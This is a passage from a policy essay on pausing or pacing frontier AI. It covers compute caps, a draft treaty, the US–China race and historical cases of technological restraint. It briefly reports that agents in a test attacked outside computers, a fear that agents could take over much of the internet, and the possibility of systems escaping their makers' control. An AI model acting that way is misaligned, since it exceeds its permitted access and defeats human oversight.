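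The condition about public support partly answers the charge of overreach, because it would give everyone a say in a decision that a few companies now make. The condition about scientists is harder to apply, because they might never agree that a system is safe until somebody has built one, in which case a temporary ban would become permanent. The signatories could reply that researchers can learn from weaker systems, but they don't say how much agreement would be enough or who would judge.

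Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had already described how governments might enforce such a ban. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these traits, such as a program that designs proteins brilliantly but does nothing else. He wants governments, led by the United States and China, to cap computing power at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ a second for running it. He would also make developers liable for the harm their most dangerous systems do. The caps would give researchers time to find out whether anyone can control systems that combine all three traits, and would stay in place until someone can.

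In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed something much stricter. Their draft international agreement, again led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but governments would track AI chips and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. MIRI's researchers concede that it would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing to build superintelligence is worse.

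### Pacing instead of pausing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a milder demand. They signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories thought AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also thought society might need time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or say how long a future one should last.

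The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this modesty explains why so many senior people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He also reports a rough count that puts the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement for playing down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. But the signatories only had to agree that the ability to slow down is worth having, and someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent can accept that.

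Amodei went further in September, asking companies to slow down now because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers during a test that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to spend that time on more careful operations, testing, alignment and interpretability (the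 study of what happens inside AI models).

Two months later, Amodei (2026) suggested legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that finishes a model much more capable than the last would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop others. An agency could lengthen the wait. Researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime, so the rule would weaken the feedback between one model and the next without halting work.

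Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used a mathematical model to estimate how much delay the rule would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a wide range, and they assume that companies apply the rule to every improvement from January 2027. If they are roughly right, the rule alone would provide much less than the year or two Amodei wants, unless the agency made the wait much longer.

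Lifland and his colleagues also think a year or two is too short. They don't expect anyone to learn how to make superintelligence reliably safe in that time, so they want an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China for a slowdown of many years. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks "very small". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Much of the disagreement about how long a slowdown should last is therefore about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and nobody has solved enough of that problem to know.

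### Why chips matter

Joy thought the technologies he feared would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because they depend on ideas rather than on materials that must be mined and refined. Advanced AI also needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control these chips more easily than software or data. Inspectors can detect large data centres, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, chips can be counted, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

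Inspectors can enforce a high cap more easily than a low one. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model. A company would need about 290,000 H100s to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, and they would use as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes. Newer chips would reduce the number, but a data centre of that size is hard to hide. A company would need only about 290 H100s to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in the same time, and they would fit in an ordinary office building. MIRI therefore wants governments to monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, since a cluster of that size would take about five years to reach the limit.

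Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on computing power. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A government that wanted to keep the same capability out of reach would have to lower the cap repeatedly or restrict the research that makes training cheaper. MIRI would restrict the research, which is a version of Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will drift into this kind of control.

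Counting chips is also easier than finding out what they are doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, contrasts Amodei's speed limit with the treaties that limited nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions, so Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. The column objects that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators. A US law that put the evaluators on the government's payroll would meet this objection for American companies but not for Chinese ones.

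### The problem of unused computing power

Some people think a slowdown would make AI more dangerous by letting unused computing power build up. OpenAI expressed a form of this worry in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), suggesting that if AGI comes sooner, there will be less of a "compute overhang" and a more gradual transition.

Suppose developers normally quadruple the computing power in their largest training runs every year. If they paused these runs for two years while factories kept making chips, they could then train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one. They would skip the model with four times as much, in which researchers might have noticed a new danger while it was still mild.

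The jump would only return developers to where they would have been without the pause. By then, researchers would have had two years to study existing models, which Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". But they would not have had the intermediate models to study, so the pause is worthwhile only if they learn more from the extra time than they would have learned from those models. A government can avoid the jump by raising its cap in steps, for example by letting training runs quadruple each year after the pause.

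The objection is strongest against a rule that stops only training. Companies would keep buying chips to run their existing products, and their researchers would keep finding better methods. In Lifland's model, if a company postpones a major training run by six weeks but continues its research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. A 14-day wait before using each new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up, because the wait slows research. Aguirre's limit on computing power for running models and MIRI's tracking of chips also cover more than training.

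### Would the careful lose to the careless?

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a more reckless rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Grace questioned whether the AI race has this structure. If racing is likely enough to kill the winner too, joining the race is a mistake even for a selfish competitor.

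A simple model shows when she is right. Suppose two laboratories each value winning at 100, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. If both are careful, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is some chance of catastrophe, and a laboratory that races alone wins if the catastrophe doesn't happen. One laboratory can then expect the following:

| What the laboratories do | If racing has a 10% chance of catastrophe | If racing has a 30% chance of catastrophe |
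|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| It races and its rival is careful | 80 | 40 |
| Both race | 35 | 5 |
| It is careful and its rival races | −10 | −30 |

When the chance is 10 per cent, a laboratory does better by racing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the chance is 30 per cent, a laboratory does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or being careful. Above 25 per cent, where the change occurs, the laboratories need a way to trust each other more than they need a punishment for cheating. An alarming accident could therefore change how a laboratory behaves, even without a new law.

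Within one country, a government can solve this problem by binding every company at once. Amodei wants this partly because some agreements between competitors to slow down would be legally difficult. Others want the companies to start without waiting for the federal government. In a September 2026 letter, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the leading laboratories to coordinate, saying this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

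China is a harder case, because American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about six and a half months but notes that American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power and that Chinese companies depend on American help.

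ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines how much of China's progress would continue if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers learn from American models, copy proven methods and buy training materials that have become cheaper. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that without these advantages, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

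A limit on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but by a smaller proportion than the computing power given up, because each step forward takes several times as much computing power as the last. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from another research group, IFP, which implies that a 16-fold advantage is worth about 13 months before any drafting. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, the 13 months would shrink to about ten. IFP estimates that drafting now recovers half of the lead for China. If it still did so after the limit, the actual lead would fall from about six and a half months to about five.

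These figures are rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a 10-fold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make American companies' position more secure, but the advantage could shrink if China learned to make better chips or bought more abroad. Still, all the estimates suggest that the United States could adopt modest limits alone without falling behind.

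They don't suggest that it could take as long as it liked. Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than the present lead, which helps explain why he also wants tighter chip controls and stronger protection against copying. Lifland's slowdown of many years would need China's agreement. The New Indian Express column describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which chip controls don't remove the trailing side's reason to race when the leader pauses. The trailing side loses that reason only when it comes to fear a catastrophe more. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour with Beijing may do more for a long slowdown than another export restriction.

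### Changing the order

Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. For instance, he wanted defences against nanotechnology to be ready before many independent groups could use it as a weapon. He asked anyone with influence over research, including governments and funders, to pursue this approach indefinitely. A person can accept his technological completion conjecture and still think the order is worth changing.

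Delaying only dangerous research can have a different effect from slowing all research. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twelve, leaving people exposed for two years. If everyone works a sixth more slowly, the capability arrives in twelve years and the defence in about fourteen and a half, so the exposure grows to nearly two and a half years. If only the dangerous research is delayed by three years, the defence arrives first. People who want extra time for AI safety therefore have to keep safety work at full speed while other work slows, which is difficult when both depend on the same companies, chips and researchers.

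Buterin's defensive acceleration, set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), mostly means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, provided that they don't require a central authority. Cleaner indoor air protects people from a new germ whether it came from a laboratory or an animal, and secure software protects a bank from both human and AI hackers. Buterin wants governments, companies and volunteers to build such things now. Joy's objection that shields are as dangerous as weapons doesn't apply to ventilation, but it does apply to some AI tools, because a model that finds software flaws for owners to repair can also find them for thieves.

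In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin proposed that, as well as defence, the world should prepare a way to cut global computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large-scale AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies to keep running. He would use this only if holding AI developers liable for harm proved insufficient, to give defenders time to prepare.

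The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson worry more about work and power than about catastrophe. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that societies can choose between technologies that replace workers and those that make workers more productive or give them new tasks. A diagnostic tool might do a nurse's job, or it might let her treat conditions she now has to refer to a doctor. They want governments to fund research into assistive tools and stop favouring machines in the tax system, and they want workers to have more say in how employers use technology.

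They point out that the United States taxes labour at roughly 25 per cent but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. Suppose that, before tax, a job costs $60,000 a year with a worker and $70,000 with a machine. After tax the worker costs $75,000 and the machine $73,500, so the employer buys the machine even though the worker is cheaper for society as a whole. Equal tax rates would reverse that decision, but not if the machine cost $20,000, and the founders of Mechanize expect machines to become that cheap. This kind of steering therefore works best while the two options are close in price, which is also Drago's reason for building assistive AI early.

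### What the price of solar power shows

Drago cites renewable energy as a case in which people deliberately changed the path of technology. In 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of new solar panels twenty years of payments at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, far above the market price. Other governments also subsidised panels, and China later subsidised the factories that made them. The world's solar capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2000 to 1,000 gigawatts in 2022.

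The price of solar panels has historically fallen by about a fifth each time total capacity doubled. Ten doublings should therefore have cut the price to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its original level, and the actual fall was somewhat larger. Capacity grew by about 37 per cent a year over those 22 years. If it had grown by 15 per cent a year without subsidies, ten doublings would have taken about 50 years, and panels would have become this cheap around 2050.

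The calculation assumes that building more panels makes them cheaper. But cheaper panels also increase sales, so the figures would look much the same if the price had fallen steadily for other reasons while sales grew. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) therefore examined the separate causes of falling costs, such as better cells and larger factories, and attributed about 60 per cent of the decline between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. That supports Drago, although the estimate depends on their judgement of what companies would have done without the policies.

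The subsidies steered energy development by changing which kind of power station came first, even if cheap solar power was coming anyway, as a determinist might argue. A coal power station can run for forty years, and countries that had cheap panels in 2022 could avoid building coal stations that they would have built if panels had stayed expensive until 2050.

The example of solar power supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument more than Buterin's. Solar panels compete with coal for the same customers, just as tools that assist workers compete with machines that replace them. In both cases, making one cheaper reduces demand for the other. A better email filter makes fraud less profitable, but nobody buys it in place of a model that writes fraudulent emails. Solar power is also a poor precedent for holding a technology back, because governments sped it up, and one country could begin without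 asking others to give anything up.

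## Have people ever held back a useful technology?

Solar panels show that governments can speed up a technology, but it is less clear whether anyone can hold back a technology that others want. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons and encryption as evidence that restraint fails, while people who want to slow AI cite cloning and germ warfare as evidence that it can work.

To judge how much each case has in common with AI, it helps to ask how large an advantage people gave up, whether they had a substitute, whether anyone could detect a breach, and how long the restraint lasted. Giving up a technology is easy for a country that loses little by doing so, has a substitute, and can see that its rivals are giving it up too.

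### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous use of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing his proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The US Department of Energy's history of the period describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

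The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which suggest that a better-drafted plan would also have failed. A scientific adviser warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection, and Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international control. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who had represented the Soviet Union on the commission, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

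*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that AI researchers have drawn from this failure. One is that rivals will consider a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead. An agreement that froze Chinese AI behind American AI would have the same weakness. Another is that a new technology can briefly make governments consider proposals they would normally dismiss, although most of those proposals fail.

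Governments had more success with the narrower aim of limiting how many countries had nuclear weapons. As a presidential candidate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations could have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, he said he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (HistoryCentral, *Press Conference March 21, 1963*). There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, after India had tested a device. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

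The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, may not deserve credit for the whole difference. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said his numbers would come true "unless we are successful". American intelligence agencies, in a June 1963 estimate published by the Wilson Center, predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012) points out that in October 1964 they named India as the only likely newcomer and wrongly thought that Israel had probably not yet decided to build nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation could be credited with preventing sixteen nuclear powers if we start from Kennedy's highest figure of 25, but very few if we start from the intelligence estimates. Those estimates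 may also have assumed that the United States would keep pressing its allies not to build nuclear weapons, so they don't show what would have happened without any effort to prevent proliferation.

The histories of particular countries are better evidence. In early 1963, a secret Pentagon study listed eight countries as candidates to build nuclear weapons. China, India, Israel and South Africa did so, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. Taiwan and South Korea dropped their programmes under American pressure. Several of the countries that abstained could rely on American protection, which partly substituted for a bomb of their own. Inspectors could also look for reactors and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide, and seismometers could detect most tests.

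People did not hold back the invention of nuclear weapons, but they probably limited their spread. That success now looks less secure. SIPRI notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and that in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise not to develop, make or keep biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that the convention has 187 member states and no formal way to verify compliance.

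The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

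The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years without anyone being able to prove it. The breach did not ruin the countries that complied, because they had given up little. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons also act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that releases them. A country that secretly built transformative AI while its rivals abstained might gain far more than the Soviet Union did from its anthrax.

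Grace lists biological weapons among the valuable technologies that people have slowed, but adds that perhaps they "just aren't useful". The Soviet programme is evidence that at least one government disagreed, since few governments would pay so many people to work in secret on something they thought useless.

### Three cases from biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments and still ruled out the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes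 of Health issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the work proved safer than many had feared. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

Most of the postponed research therefore waited only about seven months. The case shows that scientists can stop useful work while they agree on precautions, which is roughly what the signatories of the 2023 letter on AI wanted. It is weaker evidence that they can stop for long, or when billions of dollars are at stake. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, governments paid for most of them, and a scientist who ignored the moratorium could expect to lose funding and reputation.

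Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Chinese researchers announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is probably not purely technical. But parents who can't conceive have other options, such as donated eggs and sperm, and cloned animals often die early. Cloning would also be of little use to an army, because a cloned soldier would take eighteen years to grow up and would have a different upbringing from the original.

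A clinic might be able to clone a baby secretly, but a scientist who wanted the credit would have to reveal it. He Jiankui revealed his use of another forbidden technique in 2018, when he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

The most recent case is the mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made. Many molecules in living things can be left- or right-handed, like gloves. Every known organism makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves,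 asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the work unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so its absence today isn't evidence that their call has worked. They also gave up few known benefits. Mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The case is more useful as a reply to the ignorance charge. These researchers foresaw a specific danger and acted before companies or careers depended on the technology, when changing course was easier.

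### Strong encryption

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell it at home, but the web browsers they exported usually had to use 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, so a computer testing a million a second could try them all in 13 days. The same computer would need about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long for the 128-bit keys that Americans could use.

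The restrictions did not last. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators looked into his case for three years, then dropped it without charges. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority recover the keys. A researcher found a flaw in the chip the next year, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it. Officials lifted most of the export limits in 2000.

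Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years. The Clipper chip did, but the export limits lasted through most of the 1990s. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, which left their users open to attack. The government did delay the spread of good encryption, and this made ordinary people less secure.

It couldn't stop that spread for long because a program is free to copy and easy to use in secret. Programmers abroad could also write their own. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to an AI model with published weights.

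### The cases compared

The following answers are judgements, and some of them could be argued either way.

| Technology | Advantage given up | Substitutes | Could anyone detect a breach? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, within a few years | Protection by a nuclear ally, for some countries | Usually | Not at all for the first builders; over 50 years for most countries |
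| Biological weapons | Small for countries with nuclear weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Poorly | Over 50 years for most countries; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Human cloning | Small and slow to arrive | Other fertility treatments | Partly | Nearly 30 years so far |
| Recombinant DNA | Large in the long run, but little was lost in a short pause | Less risky experiments | Fairly well | About seven months, then safety rules |
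| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Weaker encryption | Hardly at all | Most of a decade for exports |
| Mirror bacteria | Small, as far as anyone knows | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Probably, while the work needs a large project | Since December 2024; not yet tested |

When people have held back a technology for a long time, they have usually given up only a small advantage. The exception is nuclear weapons, where many countries gave up a large advantage for decades, with the help of inspections and alliances. Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the cases were not chosen at random.

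### How researchers have collected cases

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas looks beyond the famous examples to technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. His longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation. The list includes Edward Teller's design for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radioactive "death dust", and an early Soviet version of the internet. Maas also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. If that count includes all nine of today's nuclear powers, about three-quarters of the programmes did not lead to a lasting arsenal.

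People have held back technologies for different reasons. American officials dropped some exotic weapons because of the risks or because of treaties, while infighting among Soviet officials held back their missile programme. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than you would expect from the interests of the people involved. He doesn't claim that restraint over AI would be easy or wise, and he notes that AI lacks some features that helped in the past, such as a long period of development with nothing to sell.

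AI Impacts, the research group that Grace founded, looked for a narrower kind of case. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a technology from which someone could have expected to gain a lot, but which they declined because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, and then investigated promising ones. They have studied three in detail, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

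- Geoengineering, which in this case means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments.
- Nuclear power could have saved $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in countries that restricted it.
- Challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid pandemic.

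In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* for AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa identified what the cases had in common. Social norms were powerful, particularly when they supported enforceable rules. A company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Governments could also slow a technology's development by limiting its use. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, much as solar panels later did, until opposition and regulation from about 1970 reduced the number built and gave engineers fewer chances to learn.

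Korzekwa mainly questions who would have received the benefits. Vaccinating people a month earlier might have been worth trillions to the world, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that money. If nobody who could have acted stood to gain much, the temptation was smaller than the total benefits suggest.

### Forgotten restraint and imaginary restraint

Any collection of historical cases can mislead, because historians write a great deal about the hydrogen bomb and very little about weapons that were designed but never built. Maas thinks this makes people underestimate how often societies have held back technologies. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

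On the other hand, there was little demand for many abandoned technologies. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also very expensive, and missiles could do the same job. Maas suggests that electric cars lost popularity in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and ran down quickly. AI Impacts' list of plausible but uninvestigated cases includes airships, which had to compete with aeroplanes.

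A made-up example shows how large both errors can be. Suppose that engineers propose 100 technologies. People build 50, abandon 20 that they wanted but thought too dangerous, and drop 30 that weren't worth the money. They wanted 70 and held back 20 of those, so the true rate of restraint is 29 per cent. A historian who knows about everything that was built, but only 2 of the 20 abandoned as too dangerous, will put the rate at 2 out of 52, or 4 per cent. Another historian who finds all 50 unbuilt technologies, but mistakes every one for a case of restraint, will put it at 50 out of 100, or 50 per cent.

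Nobody knows which error is larger, so we can't tell from a list of 160 candidates how often restraint succeeds. Researchers can still examine each case for signs that people wanted the technology. A government probably did if it spent heavily before stopping, or cheated when it thought nobody could see. By that standard, South Africa's bombs are a much better example of restraint than Teller's, because South Africa had built them and knew they worked.

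### Does restraint fail whenever the advantage is large?

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues published the rule that restraint fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". All the cases they discuss were already known by then, and the rule's conditions closely match the awkward ones, since nuclear power had substitutes and the benefits of cloning would come slowly. Forming a hypothesis from past cases is normal, but those same cases can't then confirm it.

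Their other examples are also weaker than they look. Catholic monarchs who licensed and censored printing failed to stop Protestantism, but they were trying to control what people printed, and many of them used presses themselves. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers got the designs out. Keeping a technology already in use from spreading abroad is a different problem from preventing its invention.

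The rule could mean that somebody will develop such a technology, or that no country can do without it. Nuclear weapons fit the first meaning but contradict the second, because 184 of the 193 members of the United Nations don't have them, including rich countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada that could have built them long ago. Mechanize's founders need the second meaning when they argue that any country which declines advanced AI will quickly fall behind. They could answer that AI would make its adopters richer every year, whereas a nuclear arsenal mostly sits in storage. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on forecasts of AI's economic effects rather than on nuclear history.

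Even on the first meaning, there have been few real tests. Of the six technologies in the table, only nuclear weapons and encryption clearly offered their adopters a large and quick advantage. If restraint had a 50% chance of failing regardless of the advantage, it would fail in both cases a quarter of the time. Adding the printing press and industrial machinery would make the record look stronger, but Barnett and colleagues chose those examples because restraint had failed.

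Challenge trials may be the best evidence against the rule. In 2020 a government that got a vaccine a month sooner could have saved many of its citizens and reopened its economy before its rivals, yet no country used such trials to test a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several. The founders could say that a month's lead is not overwhelming, or that a way of testing vaccines isn't a technology in their sense. Japan may be another exception. Its rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years, although historians dispute how strictly. But Japan was also at peace and largely cut off from foreign rivals, so the restrictions put it at little competitive disadvantage.

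A fair test would need experts to name the most tempting technologies in advance, as the reply to Drago's complaint suggested. If people then went without several of them for decades, despite being able to build them, that would be strong evidence against the rule.

### How AI compares

The advantage AI offers is closer in size to that of nuclear weapons than to that of cloning. Companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI and spend far more on developing it, and governments expect it to matter in war. Korzekwa thinks its developers can probably keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear power stations could. But the advantage of the next, more powerful system is a forecast. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay by the researcher behind AI Impacts' case studies, points out that officials do not know whether AI will deliver the growth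 its developers promise. And a system that is likely to escape its makers' control offers them no advantage, although they may not realise this in time.

Narrow AI programs can substitute for the most general systems for many purposes. A hospital that wants to read scans faster can use a program that does nothing else, and a government that bans the most general systems could still allow that program. No such program would replace all human labour or do original research in every field. Restricting the most capable systems would therefore be a fairly small loss for people who want better tools, but a very large one for those who, like Mechanize's founders, want full automation.

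Detection is easier than it was for encryption, at least while leading models need so many specialised chips from so few factories. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore forbid research into making chips that governments can't track. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the opportunity to monitor chips may not last. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before monitoring fails. Korzekwa notes that a half-built nuclear power station is hard to mistake for anything else, but inspectors who find a data centre can't easily tell what it is being used for.

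Korzekwa also points to a difference that the four questions miss. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents half of them removes about half the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a policy as successful as nuclear non-proliferation would not be enough, because nine countries have the bomb despite it. That argument applies to a lasting ban, whereas a policy that only has to delay the first dangerous system by a year or two can succeed even if someone eventually builds it.

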